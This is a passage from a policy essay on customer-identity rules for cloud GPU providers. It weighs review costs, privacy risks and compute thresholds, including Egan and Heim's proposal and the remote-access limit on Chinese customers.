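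The same $4,500 review would add little to the cost of serving a large GPU customer. Renting 222 B300s for a year costs about $14 million at the November 2026 price of $7.19 per GPU-hour, and the review is 0.03% of that. A provider could give the most expensive bank review to more than 8,600 large customers for the cost of checking a million accounts at $39 each.

A provider could also run a $39 check on a million accounts and then a $4,500 review of the largest 1,000. This would cost $43.5 million, nearly 90% of it for the small accounts. Cost is therefore a strong objection to checking every customer, which the 2024 proposal came close to requiring, but a weak objection to checking large customers thoroughly.

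These figures leave out some expenses. The provider would have to repeat its reviews because owners change, and tracing a parent company through several countries can take much longer than a week. The cost would also be harder for a small neocloud to bear than for Microsoft. But a provider that can arrange a $14 million rental can probably afford to have someone read a Chinese company register.

### Privacy and the threshold

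A general identity rule would also create large new stores of personal data. A provider with a million customers would hold copies of passports or ID numbers that a thief could steal or a government could demand. Some people, such as journalists hosting leaked documents or dissidents running banned websites, have good reasons to rent a server without giving their names. Some respondents in 2021 raised possible conflicts with European and Californian privacy law, while others wanted the rules to give police easier access to domain registration data. The Commerce Department answered that it had tried to keep its proposal consistent with US and international obligations.

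Egan and Heim reply that a high threshold would exempt almost all customers. A provider could identify large customers from its billing records, without reading anyone's files or asking hobbyists for ID. Even the remote-access threshold, which is very low by the standards of frontier training, corresponds to spending about $14 million a year on B300s, far more than a journalist would spend on hosting a website.

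Egan and Heim go too far in claiming that this approach needs no privacy trade-offs. They accept that providers would have to cooperate to stop customers from splitting their work to stay below the threshold. Providers or the government would have to compare customer records to notice that one company rents from five clouds. Those records could reveal a startup's plans to its competitors. Egan and Heim also want the government to explain what providers may share without breaking antitrust law.

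A compute threshold also leaves out people who can do harm with one server. Raising it protects more people's privacy but lets more small-scale misuse go unexamined, and better compute measurement wouldn't remove that tradeoff.

The remote-access rule may be more intrusive than its threshold suggests. If an operator has to add all its Chinese customers together, 94 companies that each rent one server with eight H100s would reach the limit of 12 million TPP. The operator would then need to know where even its smallest customers are headquartered, and it would have to ask all of them to find out which are Chinese. It could ask a single question at sign-up about where the customer and its ultimate parent are based, and request documents only when the combined total came close to the limit. A company with a Chinese parent could lie on the form, but hiding the parent would be much harder once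 the company wanted hundreds of GPUs and had to negotiate a contract.
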